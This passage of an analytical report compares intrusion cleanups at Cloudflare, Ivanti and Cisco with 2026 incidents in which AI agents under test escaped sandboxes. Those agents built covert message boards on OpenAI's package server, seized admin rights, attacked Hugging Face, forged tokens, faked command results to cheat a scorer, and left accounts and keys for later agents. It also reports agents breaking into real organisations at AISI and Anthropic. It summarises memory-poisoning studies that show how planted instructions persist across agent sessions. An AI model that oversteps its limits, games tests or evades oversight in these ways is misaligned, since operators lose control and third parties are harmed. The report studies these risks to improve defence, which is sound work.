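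By then the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, and looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories. They had also gathered 76 repositories on the compromised server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the intruder had copied these out of the network, so it treated them as stolen. It said the intruder had not reached customer data or the global network. CrowdStrike, a security company Cloudflare hired to investigate independently, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

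Cloudflare's second cleanup was much larger than its first. Between 27 November and 5 January, a large part of its technical staff replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to access a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare returned equipment from there to the manufacturers for inspection. It replaced the hardware although the manufacturers found nothing.

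An eviction-grade reset replaces every tainted credential and rebuilds every machine, and this case supports the first step more strongly than the second. The October cleanup failed because Cloudflare had not replaced all the tainted credentials, and as far as anyone knows, doing so would have prevented the November intrusion. Prince and colleagues justify the rebuild as protection in case they had overlooked something in their logs, and after October they had good reason to doubt that their lists were complete. But the investigators reported no foothold beyond those that Cloudflare had already removed by 24 November, so the results don't show that the rebuild was necessary.

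### The reset that could leave an intruder in control of an Ivanti gateway

Ivanti makes gateways that employees use to connect to their employer's network from outside. In early 2024, attackers were combining several flaws in these devices to get past the login and run their own commands. Ivanti released fixes in early February. According to iTnews' *Ivanti follows CISA discovery with new protection tool*, Ivanti also told customers to factory-reset their devices, which would remove any intruder who had set up a way to keep their access.

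On 29 February CISA (2024) and its partner agencies warned that an intruder might keep root-level access, the highest level of control over a device, even after a factory reset. According to their joint advisory, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) also published, CISA established this in its own laboratory research. The advisory is evidence that a reset can fail in this way, but it does not identify a victim who reset a gateway and then lost data to the same intruder. SC Media reported Ivanti's objection that a remote attacker who tried CISA's method would lose the connection to the device.

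CISA had stronger evidence about Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, which customers used to look for unauthorised changes. The tool had failed to detect a compromise during several real incidents. SC Media describes how intruders evaded it, for example by overwriting files, changing their dates and restoring part of the device's storage to an apparently clean state. Ivanti released an improved version of the tool.

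These findings weakened the two usual reasons for trusting a gateway after a cleanup, that the owner had reset it and that the checker had found nothing wrong. The advisory told organisations to assume that intruders had probably compromised the user and service credentials stored on affected gateways.

### The Cisco implant that survived updates and restarts

This kind of failure also occurred outside the laboratory, in the Cisco case. In September 2025 attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. CISA's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* ordered federal agencies to find their Cisco firewalls and update those they meant to keep. It also required them to search for intruders, in some cases by sending CISA a copy of a firewall's memory.

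At one agency, the intruders had installed two programs before the agency applied Cisco's fixes. According to CyberScoop, they used the first, Line Viper, to reach the firewall's settings, credentials and encryption keys. They then added Firestarter, a back door that runs any code the intruders send with a network request containing a hidden sequence. Firestarter stayed on the devices after the fixes, and in March 2026 the intruders used it to install Line Viper again. The Record reported that they did not need to exploit the original flaws again.

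An update closes the hole an intruder used but may leave behind what the intruder installed. Cisco explained in its April 2026 advisory that the persistence mechanism was in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software. Restarting the device with its normal commands did not clear it either. Someone had to unplug the power cord and plug it back in. One likely explanation is that a hidden program has time to save itself during an orderly shutdown but not during a power cut.

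Cisco advised owners not to rely on unplugging the device, since a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. It strongly recommended reimaging, which means rebuilding the device's software. If a compromise was confirmed, Cisco said owners should also distrust every setting and replace all passwords, certificates and keys. Together, these steps are close to an eviction-grade reset of a single device.

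Owners could not rely on a search for the implant to decide which firewalls to reset. Cisco published a command that searches for a process called lina_cs, but warned that the intruders could change the name. A legitimate process with the same name could also get stuck and cause a false alarm. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, therefore required cloud providers to install Cisco's new patch even if they found no sign of compromise, and to physically unplug their devices.

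For an AI agent, the comparable layer is the surrounding software, which a light reset restarts but does not replace.

### How often do evicted intruders return?

The four cases show how evictions can fail, but not how often they do. Failures are much more likely to attract attention than successes. A company that deletes one malicious program, changes three passwords and never sees the intruder again has little reason to write about it. If such unreported successes are common, published cases make light cleanups look less effective than they are.

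There is also an error in the other direction, because a failed eviction looks like a success until someone discovers the intruder. A survey of OPM in January 2015 would have recorded the Big Bang as a success. Cloudflare's October post described a successful response, and for almost four weeks its logs contained no evidence to the contrary. Some organisations that believe they evicted an intruder may be in the same position now. These cases don't show which of the two errors is larger.

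A useful failure rate would need a list of evictions drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. The SolarWinds evictions could have supplied one, but CISA's closing announcement didn't include even a count of them. Researchers would then need to follow each organisation long enough to catch late failures. A check after 90 days would have caught the failure at Cloudflare but missed those at OPM and the agency with the Cisco firewall.

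They would also have to separate surviving access from new attacks. If an intruder loses access to a company in March and gets back in during June by sending an employee a new deceptive e-mail, the March eviction may have been perfect, and rebuilding more machines in March would not have prevented the June attack. The intruders who returned to the Cisco firewall, however, used a program they had installed before the cleanup, so that eviction failed. Cloudflare's intruder had left no program behind but still had credentials from the earlier theft, so that also counts as a failed eviction. OPM is harder to classify, because X2's back door survived but X2 may not have been the intruder OPM was evicting.

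A figure for "repeat attacks" that combines all of these would therefore be a poor guide to whether a more thorough reset is worthwhile. It would be even less useful for AI agents, since much of it would reflect how often outsiders choose to attack the same victim again. The share of cleanups that left something usable behind does apply to agents, but it is the hardest part to measure because the responders who could report what was left are the ones who missed it.

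## What happened when OpenAI cleaned up after its own agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI cleaned up after them twice. On 5 and 6 July it replaced a server the agents had taken over, but within two days agents were using the replacement to reach the internet. On 19 July it began a much larger cleanup, rebuilding a compromised cluster of machines and locking away the model behind most of the activity.

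Most public information about the cleanups comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On the same day, three outside researchers published their findings from the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They cover events up to 13 July, so they can confirm how the agents returned after the first cleanup. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response and the events of 19 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

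The account of the second cleanup comes from OpenAI itself, although OpenAI (2026) said in July that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done. Neither report covers anything discovered after 26 August.

### How a package server became a message board

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Agents could fetch standard software from a package server, which stores approved copies. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory for this, and many agents shared one login to it.

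In May, agents in training began using the server to leave notes. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. The shared login let them do this without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server.

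On 26 June, agents used another flaw to become administrators of the server. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. They created two administrator accounts and later installed plug-ins, which are add-on scripts, to run commands on the server. The accounts and plug-ins were persistence mechanisms that other instances could also use.

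The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and many had tasks that were impossible to do honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### The first cleanup

OpenAI had warnings before it acted. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

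Agents were using the server so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. At 19:50 UTC the next day, staff restoring it noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas, the plug-ins and changed settings.

The responders replaced the server instead of cleaning it. They took it offline, kept its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. The new server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the new server was a fresh installation and that the switch had wiped the cache, where the server keeps copies of files it has fetched. Wiping the cache also erased the messages.

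OpenAI then closed the route that agents had used to become administrators. It stopped giving the shared login to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

For this one server, the cleanup came close to the kind of reset used to evict intruders. Because the server was rebuilt, responders didn't have to find everything the agents had left there. For example, OpenAI's timeline lists two administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June, but its description of the response mentions only one unauthorised account. Even if responders overlooked the other, it disappeared with the old server.

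### How the agents returned

The repairs seemed to work at first. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the server came online, agents working on cybersecurity tests reached the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project.

That figure probably overstates how well the repairs held, because OpenAI had paused some tests while it worked on the repairs. The earliest ExploitGym agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, so the new server may have kept agents off the internet for only about three hours after these tests resumed.

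The agents got out through a flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about, separate from the one it had just blocked. More such flaws have since come to light. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities. A rebuilt server that runs the same software has the same unknown flaws as the old one.

The message board came back that afternoon. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging messages by 17:00, using a different method, and date the first message on what became the main board to about 23:00. These times are probably consistent, because the agent that started the main board discovered it could create folders on the server about seven hours before it used a folder's name to ask for help. The 16:01 entry may have been one of its test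 folders.

This agent didn't know about the board that other agents had started earlier that day, so agents seem to have set up message boards on the new server twice, independently, within hours. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

### What the responders did not know

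OpenAI wrote that, during the first cleanup, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Others in the company had already found the board: the internal team saw it in May, and the responders of 27 June identified it too. The rebuild erased the board anyway, but it didn't show why agents kept making one.

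OpenAI found part of the answer after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed the written reasoning that its models had produced during training. Agents had sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced the habit. The agents that set up the board on 8 July ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use.

OpenAI's responders had treated the June break-in as a problem with one server. They replaced the server and blocked the flaw, then gave agents from this model access to the replacement. They may have removed everything the agents had left on the server, but they didn't know that a model still in use had learned to carry out a similar break-in. OPM had made a comparable mistake in 2014, when it evicted the intruder it could see and left another inside.

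### Hugging Face's eviction

Between 10 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents on the board took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They found users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain more and more access. They ran their own code on 41 production workers in the company's dataset service and copied four private code repositories.

The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents meant to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think most of the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Either way, the agents were cheating on a test, but Hugging Face still had to remove them from its systems.

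Hugging Face evicted the agents without knowing whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws that had let them in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Like CISA after SolarWinds, Hugging Face was more selective about which machines to rebuild than about which secrets to replace.

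Some evidence suggests that this eviction worked. On 13 July, agents found that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working. One wrongly attributed a failure to an overloaded service and decided to wait. A week later, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, although OpenAI didn't begin stopping ExploitGym runs until 19 July.

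But the attack had weakened before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect an outside process stopped the agents. Hugging Face therefore evicted a smaller and less organised group than the one that had broken in, so its success is weaker evidence of how it would have coped with the full group.

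### The key that earlier agents left behind

On 13 July, agents took control of OpenAI's package server again. At 08:46 UTC they stole its signing key and forged an administrator token, much as the SVR had forged login tokens for its victims' cloud services. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

That day, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of the server's cache that they could read without logging in. The cache also contained code for forging tokens and the means to decrypt the key. The agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the server accepted.

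OpenAI attributes this material to earlier activity in the same incident but doesn't date it. It most likely came from the theft on 13 July, because the server had started with an empty cache a week before. If so, agents left it on the new server after the first cleanup, so that cleanup didn't miss it. OpenAI did no cleanup between the theft and when the next group found the key.

OpenAI points out that agents able to make new administrator credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. A light reset of the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because it would have left the key material in the cache for the next agent to find.

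The agents' access spread well beyond the package server. By 14:43 UTC on 19 July, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents then took full control of a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI managed together. The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03, but responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In the meantime, an agent created another administrator account on the package server.

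### The second cleanup

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed the additions they had found. They shut down six pods (units of running software) that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

The responders also rebuilt systems on a larger scale than in early July. They reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and started fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, the cloud software that managed it, a database and the storage systems. OpenAI first blocked the research sandboxes from using the package server and later removed the server from that environment. It also isolated the sandboxes more strongly and at first blocked all their outbound network access.

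The agents had also left stolen credentials and attack files outside OpenAI's network. From 9 to 13 July, they had stored them in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a login they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI arranged to preserve the publicly accessible files as evidence and then remove them. It could not rebuild another company's storage service as it had rebuilt its own cluster.

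It is less clear whether OpenAI treated its secrets as strictly as its machines. In an eviction-grade reset, OpenAI would treat all 956 secrets as tainted and replace them. Its report describes removing "known footholds" and rebuilding systems, but does not mention replacing these secrets. OpenAI may have replaced them without reporting it, so outsiders can't judge whether the second cleanup met the eviction-grade standard.

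OpenAI had good reason not to rely entirely on its records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the results of their own commands. Every case they noticed was a small and obvious test, and the agents said they were trying to fool the test's scorer. But the researchers could not rule out better fakes they had missed. They also warned that agents with administrator rights on 19 July could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it the next day.

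OpenAI then turned to the models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models, and OpenAI had restricted access to the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

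This inventory was also incomplete. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Cloudflare had similarly overlooked four credentials because its staff thought nothing was using them. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them.

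### The three routes of return

Agents in this incident could regain access or resume their earlier behaviour by using what previous agents had left behind, by exploiting weaknesses that OpenAI had not fixed, or by repeating what the model had learned in training. An eviction-grade reset prevents only the first of these.

| Route of return | Example from July 2026 | Does an eviction-grade reset close it? | What else is needed |
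|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | On 19 July, agents found a stolen signing key in the cache | Yes, if it reaches every copy or makes the copies useless | Help from other companies that hold copies |
| Unpatched weaknesses | On 8 July, agents got online through another flaw in the rebuilt server | No, because the new server has the same flaw | A fix, tighter network limits or removal of the service |
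| Learned behaviour | On 8 July, agents set up new message boards on the wiped server | No, because the new instance loads the same weights | Retraining, a different model or stronger controls around it |

#### Leftovers

If OpenAI had carried out an eviction-grade reset between 13 and 19 July, it would have replaced the signing key and rebuilt the server. The key material that agents found on 19 July would then have been useless to them, whatever model they ran on. The agents that used the key did not run on the model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have retired that model on 14 July and still left the key available to them.

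Replacing the key would have been more important than wiping the cache. Agents had also sent the key to an outside site during the theft, so wiping the cache alone would have left a usable copy there. Replacing the key makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies OpenAI doesn't know about.

What an agent leaves behind can also make a restart dangerous. On 9 July, an agent placed its own software in the package server's cache under the name of a trusted test program. A test machine that started or restarted could have fetched the substitute and run it automatically, so an operator who restarted a machine to get a clean start could have installed the agent's software. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched and ran the substitute.

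The message board gave agents a memory outside their own sandboxes. Some sandboxes reset themselves during the tests, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that read messages it had written but could not remember sending. Some agents began saving notes on the board so the notes would survive these resets. The agent that had started the main board also passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and more time. Clearing only the agents' own memories would have left all these notes in place.

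#### Unpatched weaknesses

A rebuild needs to be more than a fresh copy. OpenAI wiped the server and blocked the flaw it knew about before putting it back into service on 6 July, but agents found another flaw and returned on 8 July. As far as OpenAI reported, they did not rely on anything the earlier agents had left, so replacing more credentials or rebuilding more machines in early July would probably not have stopped them.

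Some of the weaknesses were ordinary features. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could post to the main board with the minimal permissions they needed to install software, and JFrog had not specifically designed Artifactory to stop its users from communicating. Agents could have exchanged messages even through a server with no software flaws, if it let all of them create folders and read one another's.

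OpenAI closed this route in the second cleanup by withdrawing the server. It could do so quickly because it controlled the research environment and was willing to stop the tests. An operator whose agents need a shared service for their daily work would instead have to isolate each agent's use of it and watch for routes the isolation missed.

#### Learned behaviour

OpenAI's training review offers the most direct evidence that some of the behaviour came from the weights. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received the reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside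 the limits of their tasks.

The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during the training run that OpenAI reviewed, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this made agents more likely to see the package server as a possible message board. Agents repeatedly created boards, which fits that explanation, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

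But the tests also encouraged the behaviour. They gave agents impossible tasks, a long time to work on them and a server where they could see signs of one another. A capable model without this training might have done the same under those conditions. Neither investigation reports a comparison with such a model, and Wijk and colleagues did not study how the behaviour arose. The evidence supports the view that training contributed to the behaviour, but it is not enough to estimate how much.

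The conditions the models ran under also made a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure what the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how often models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product.

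OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and a low rate in a test does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a customer's coding agent is much less likely to act like the agents in ExploitGym. An operator may therefore be able to reduce a learned tendency by changing the instructions and controls around the model, without changing the weights. Restoring the old instructions along with the old weights would not reduce it, even if the operator rebuilt every machine.

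## How likely is it that an agent has left something its operator does not know about?

In a hacking test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents left a stolen signing key where later agents found it, but one incident can't show how often this happens. An operator resetting an ordinary coding agent needs to know how often agents leave things behind, how often those things could restore access or influence, and how often the operator's records miss them. Several studies from 2026 address the first question, but they give much less information about what the records miss.

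Leftovers also have different causes. An agent may leave one by accident, for example by failing to remove a scheduled job or by copying a token into a file. An outsider who hijacks the agent may plant one, usually as an instruction in its memory. Or the agent may create one, such as an account that a later instance can use, to continue its task.

### Accidental leftovers

Agents seem to be much better at repairing systems than at cleaning up afterwards. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 repair tasks. Each combination tried each task three times, with full administrator rights and usually a 30-minute limit. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, but only 38.9% of the cleanup checks (189 of 486).

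Only two tasks had cleanup checks. One, drawn from a real incident at a university computing centre, required the agent to restore a service and remove a marker showing that the incident was still open. Agents removed the marker in 1 of 54 attempts. In the other, agents often left installation files or incorrect scheduler settings in place. All 18 combinations left the cleanup incomplete in at least one attempt.

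A forgotten marker doesn't let anyone back into a system, so these figures mostly measure untidiness. But Gao and colleagues found that agents tended to stop once they saw a sign of success, and such an agent could just as easily leave a working token in a file. Some shortcuts affected security directly. Agents twice switched off a protective feature across a seven-machine system to get around one faulty profile, which would make a later intruder's job easier if nobody turned it back on.

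Agents have also accidentally left processes running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that responded to a user's request by starting two background scripts with no stopping condition, then declared "Setup Complete!" A second agent scheduled a job to check indefinitely for messages from the first. We can't estimate from these individual cases how often agents do this.

How the operator stops the agent partly determines whether such programs survive a reset. A coding agent's main program starts a command shell, which may start test runners and other helpers. If the operator kills only the main program, the operating system assigns the surviving helpers to a new parent process. They keep running, but nothing now links them to the agent.

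Muku (2026), in *MemMux*, tested three copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Killing only the main programs while the agents were working left three helper processes running, which held 525 MiB of memory. No helpers survived when Muku stopped the agents with tmux, a common terminal session manager, or with MemMux, Muku's own manager, which stops the helpers before it loses track of them. This very small trial suggests that ordinary tools can prevent this kind of leftover process.

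Muku also tested the manager's records, using simple stand-in programs instead of real agents. The manager detected all ten helpers that deliberately detached from their agents. However, it checks the running programs once a second, so it can't recognise a helper that detaches before the first check. It would probably miss a scheduled job too, because the scheduler starts the job later, outside the agent's process tree.

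Neither InfraBench's cleanup checks nor Muku's trial counted copied credentials. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding on a reset, because a copied token can restore access even if no program is left running.

### Instructions that an outsider plants in memory

A prompt injection can outlast the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the outsider's instruction to its long-term memory, it may follow that instruction in a much later session that doesn't include the original text. Suppose an e-mail falsely claims that the user wants all outgoing invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

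*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such instructions last. An agent did a series of separate tasks, such as making travel arrangements or handling bank payments, and a tool result in the first task contained one malicious instruction. The attacker did nothing after that. A memory system saved what had happened at the end of each session and supplied whatever seemed relevant at the start of the next.

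The researchers repeated the test with five memory systems. They also ran it with instructions that another model had rewritten to work better against each system, as a determined attacker might. The table gives their results for series of tasks within one field, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored at least part of the instruction | Later sessions in which memory supplied it | Runs in which the agent later acted on it | The same, with rewritten instructions |
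|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |

With the original instructions, memory stored the poison far more often than the agent acted on it. Letta, for example, stored at least part of the instruction in 99% of runs, but the agent acted on it in only 17%. In most of Letta's runs, an operator who judged the agent by its later actions would have seen nothing wrong.

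A fuller memory weakened the effect. When Yang and colleagues loaded memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed tasks from different fields, the agent acted on the instruction in 0% to 45% of runs, depending on the memory system. An agent that has worked for months may therefore be harder to influence than a new one, though the rate fell to zero only with Letta.

A planted memory can also lie dormant because nobody has raised its subject. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that a memory system retrieved planted memories for 90–95% of later questions on a related subject, but for only 3–8% of unrelated ones. An operator who asked an agent ten unrelated questions would therefore have a 43–74% chance of never retrieving the planted memory, if the retrievals were independent.

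An agent's settings also affect whether it acts on poisoned memories. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), agents that retrieved only three memories at a time stored about 99% of the poisoned entries but almost never acted on them. They were more vulnerable when they retrieved ten. An operator who raises this number to make an agent more useful could activate an instruction that had done nothing until then.

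Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because memory systems make copies. When an agent reads a planted instruction and acts on it, the memory system can save the record of that session as a new memory containing the same instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in 18–40% of the sessions in which memory supplied the original, unoptimised instruction, depending on the system.

A planted instruction can change form too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save a completed task as a procedure and load it again for similar work. If an outsider gets an extra step into the task, the agent may save that step as part of the procedure. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and may build the later steps around the malicious one. An operator who searched for the outsider's original words might not find them.

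Dash and colleagues tested several such attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agent systems with long-term memory. On average, 50% of the attacks got their content into memory, and the agents retrieved it in a later session in 41% of those cases. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly one attack in five reached a later session, although the true figure depends on how success varied between attacks. The storage rate is lower than most in MemoryDojo, perhaps because MemoryDojo saved every session automatically and counted even fragments of the instruction as stored.

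All these experiments began by exposing the agent to an attack, so they estimate how often poison survives once an agent has read it, but not how often agents read poison in ordinary work. That rate presumably varies widely, since an agent that reads e-mail from strangers is more exposed than one that works only on its company's own code.

The experiments also involved memory that nobody had cleaned. A light reset clears the agent's memory, which should remove the planted instruction and any copies there. A copy could still remain elsewhere, such as in a shared document or a procedure that the operator didn't think of as memory. Yang and colleagues left testing defences to future work, so their results don't measure how often a copy survives a light reset.

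### Leftovers an agent makes in order to carry on

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across something an agent had deliberately left behind. AISI had run a hacking challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

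One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board.

A light reset would have missed part of this, because stopping the agent and clearing its memory would not have removed a message on GitHub, and the operator could revoke the accounts only if it knew about them. AISI discovered the problem when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, rather than through a search for leftovers. Tor is a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there.

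Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, involved unsanctioned actions, but the share in which an agent left a way back in could be much lower. Sending a stranger a misleading message, for example, is unsanctioned but may give nobody continuing access. AISI describes only one agent as leaving accounts for others to reuse.

The conditions also made unsanctioned actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge, though AISI found similar behaviour in runs without this error. An office agent with normal safeguards works under very different conditions.

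The 8% figure also combines models that behaved differently. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None came from the other five models, which had 44 runs in total. These runs weren't independent either, since some agents used what an earlier one had left.

The rate of persistence could also be higher than 8%, because an agent can leave a foothold while doing exactly what its operator asked, for instance by creating a test account and failing to delete it. AISI was counting actions outside the scope of the test, so it would have had no reason to include such footholds.

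*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports two runs in which an agent arranged, without being asked, to keep running on a compromised machine. The researchers removed these arrangements. The runs show that an agent can create a persistence mechanism as a step towards another goal, but these agents' task was to break into machines and spread.

Later agents also tend to look at what earlier ones have stored. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a storage area and described it as being for their own convenience, without mentioning that another agent used it. When a list showed an agent that another had stored something, the agent read at least one of the other's entries in 213 of 215 cases in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in another. The list made the entries easy to find, and reading an entry does not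 mean acting on it. Still, an operator should not assume that a new instance will ignore its predecessor's notes unless told to read them.

Such leftovers would be harder to find if the agent concealed them. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that early versions had sometimes covered up their actions. Its monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none in the final version. This suggests that detectable cover-ups are very rare in coding work, but the monitoring may have missed others.

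### When the evidence is there but nobody has looked

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them, about one in 23,500. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

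In one of these runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Before PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour later, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

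Claude published the package to win the challenge, and nothing suggests it planned to come back. But taking the package off PyPI didn't cancel the stolen credentials or undo what the code had done on the machines that ran it. Claude had also registered an e-mail account and a PyPI account, which would not have appeared on a list of the credentials Anthropic had given it.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review on 23 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had the transcripts throughout, but its monitoring had not flagged the intrusions. An operator can therefore have a record of what an agent did and still not know what it left behind.

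This is more encouraging than having no records, because a later search of the transcript can quickly find what the operator missed. But that works only if the transcript covers everything that matters. A transcript may show that an agent uploaded a package without showing which other machines installed it, and it can't show what a background job did after the transcript ended.

### Routine, suspicious and confirmed cases

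For routine turnover, the evidence suggests that agents often leave something behind, but it doesn't show how likely those leftovers are to restore access. InfraBench's 61% failure rate on cleanup checks came from two repair tasks and consisted mostly of harmless residue. Anthropic's figure of one run in 23,500 counts only break-ins that a review found in tests where Claude's task was to attack something, and an ordinary agent could leave a token in a file without breaking into anything. Neither study measured how often ordinary work leaves a usable credential, so I would have to base any estimate on the agent's access and the operator's records.

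The likelihood for a particular agent depends mainly on which secrets it could read and whether it could create jobs or accounts without leaving a record.

The memory experiments are more useful in a suspicious case, but only if the suspicion is that the agent read a planted instruction. In MemoryDojo's basic test, agents that had read a planted instruction never acted on it in 54–85% of runs. So if an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has read one, and the agent then completes its next few tasks normally, the operator should lower that estimate only to between 6% and 9%. This assumes that an unaffected agent would also have behaved normally.

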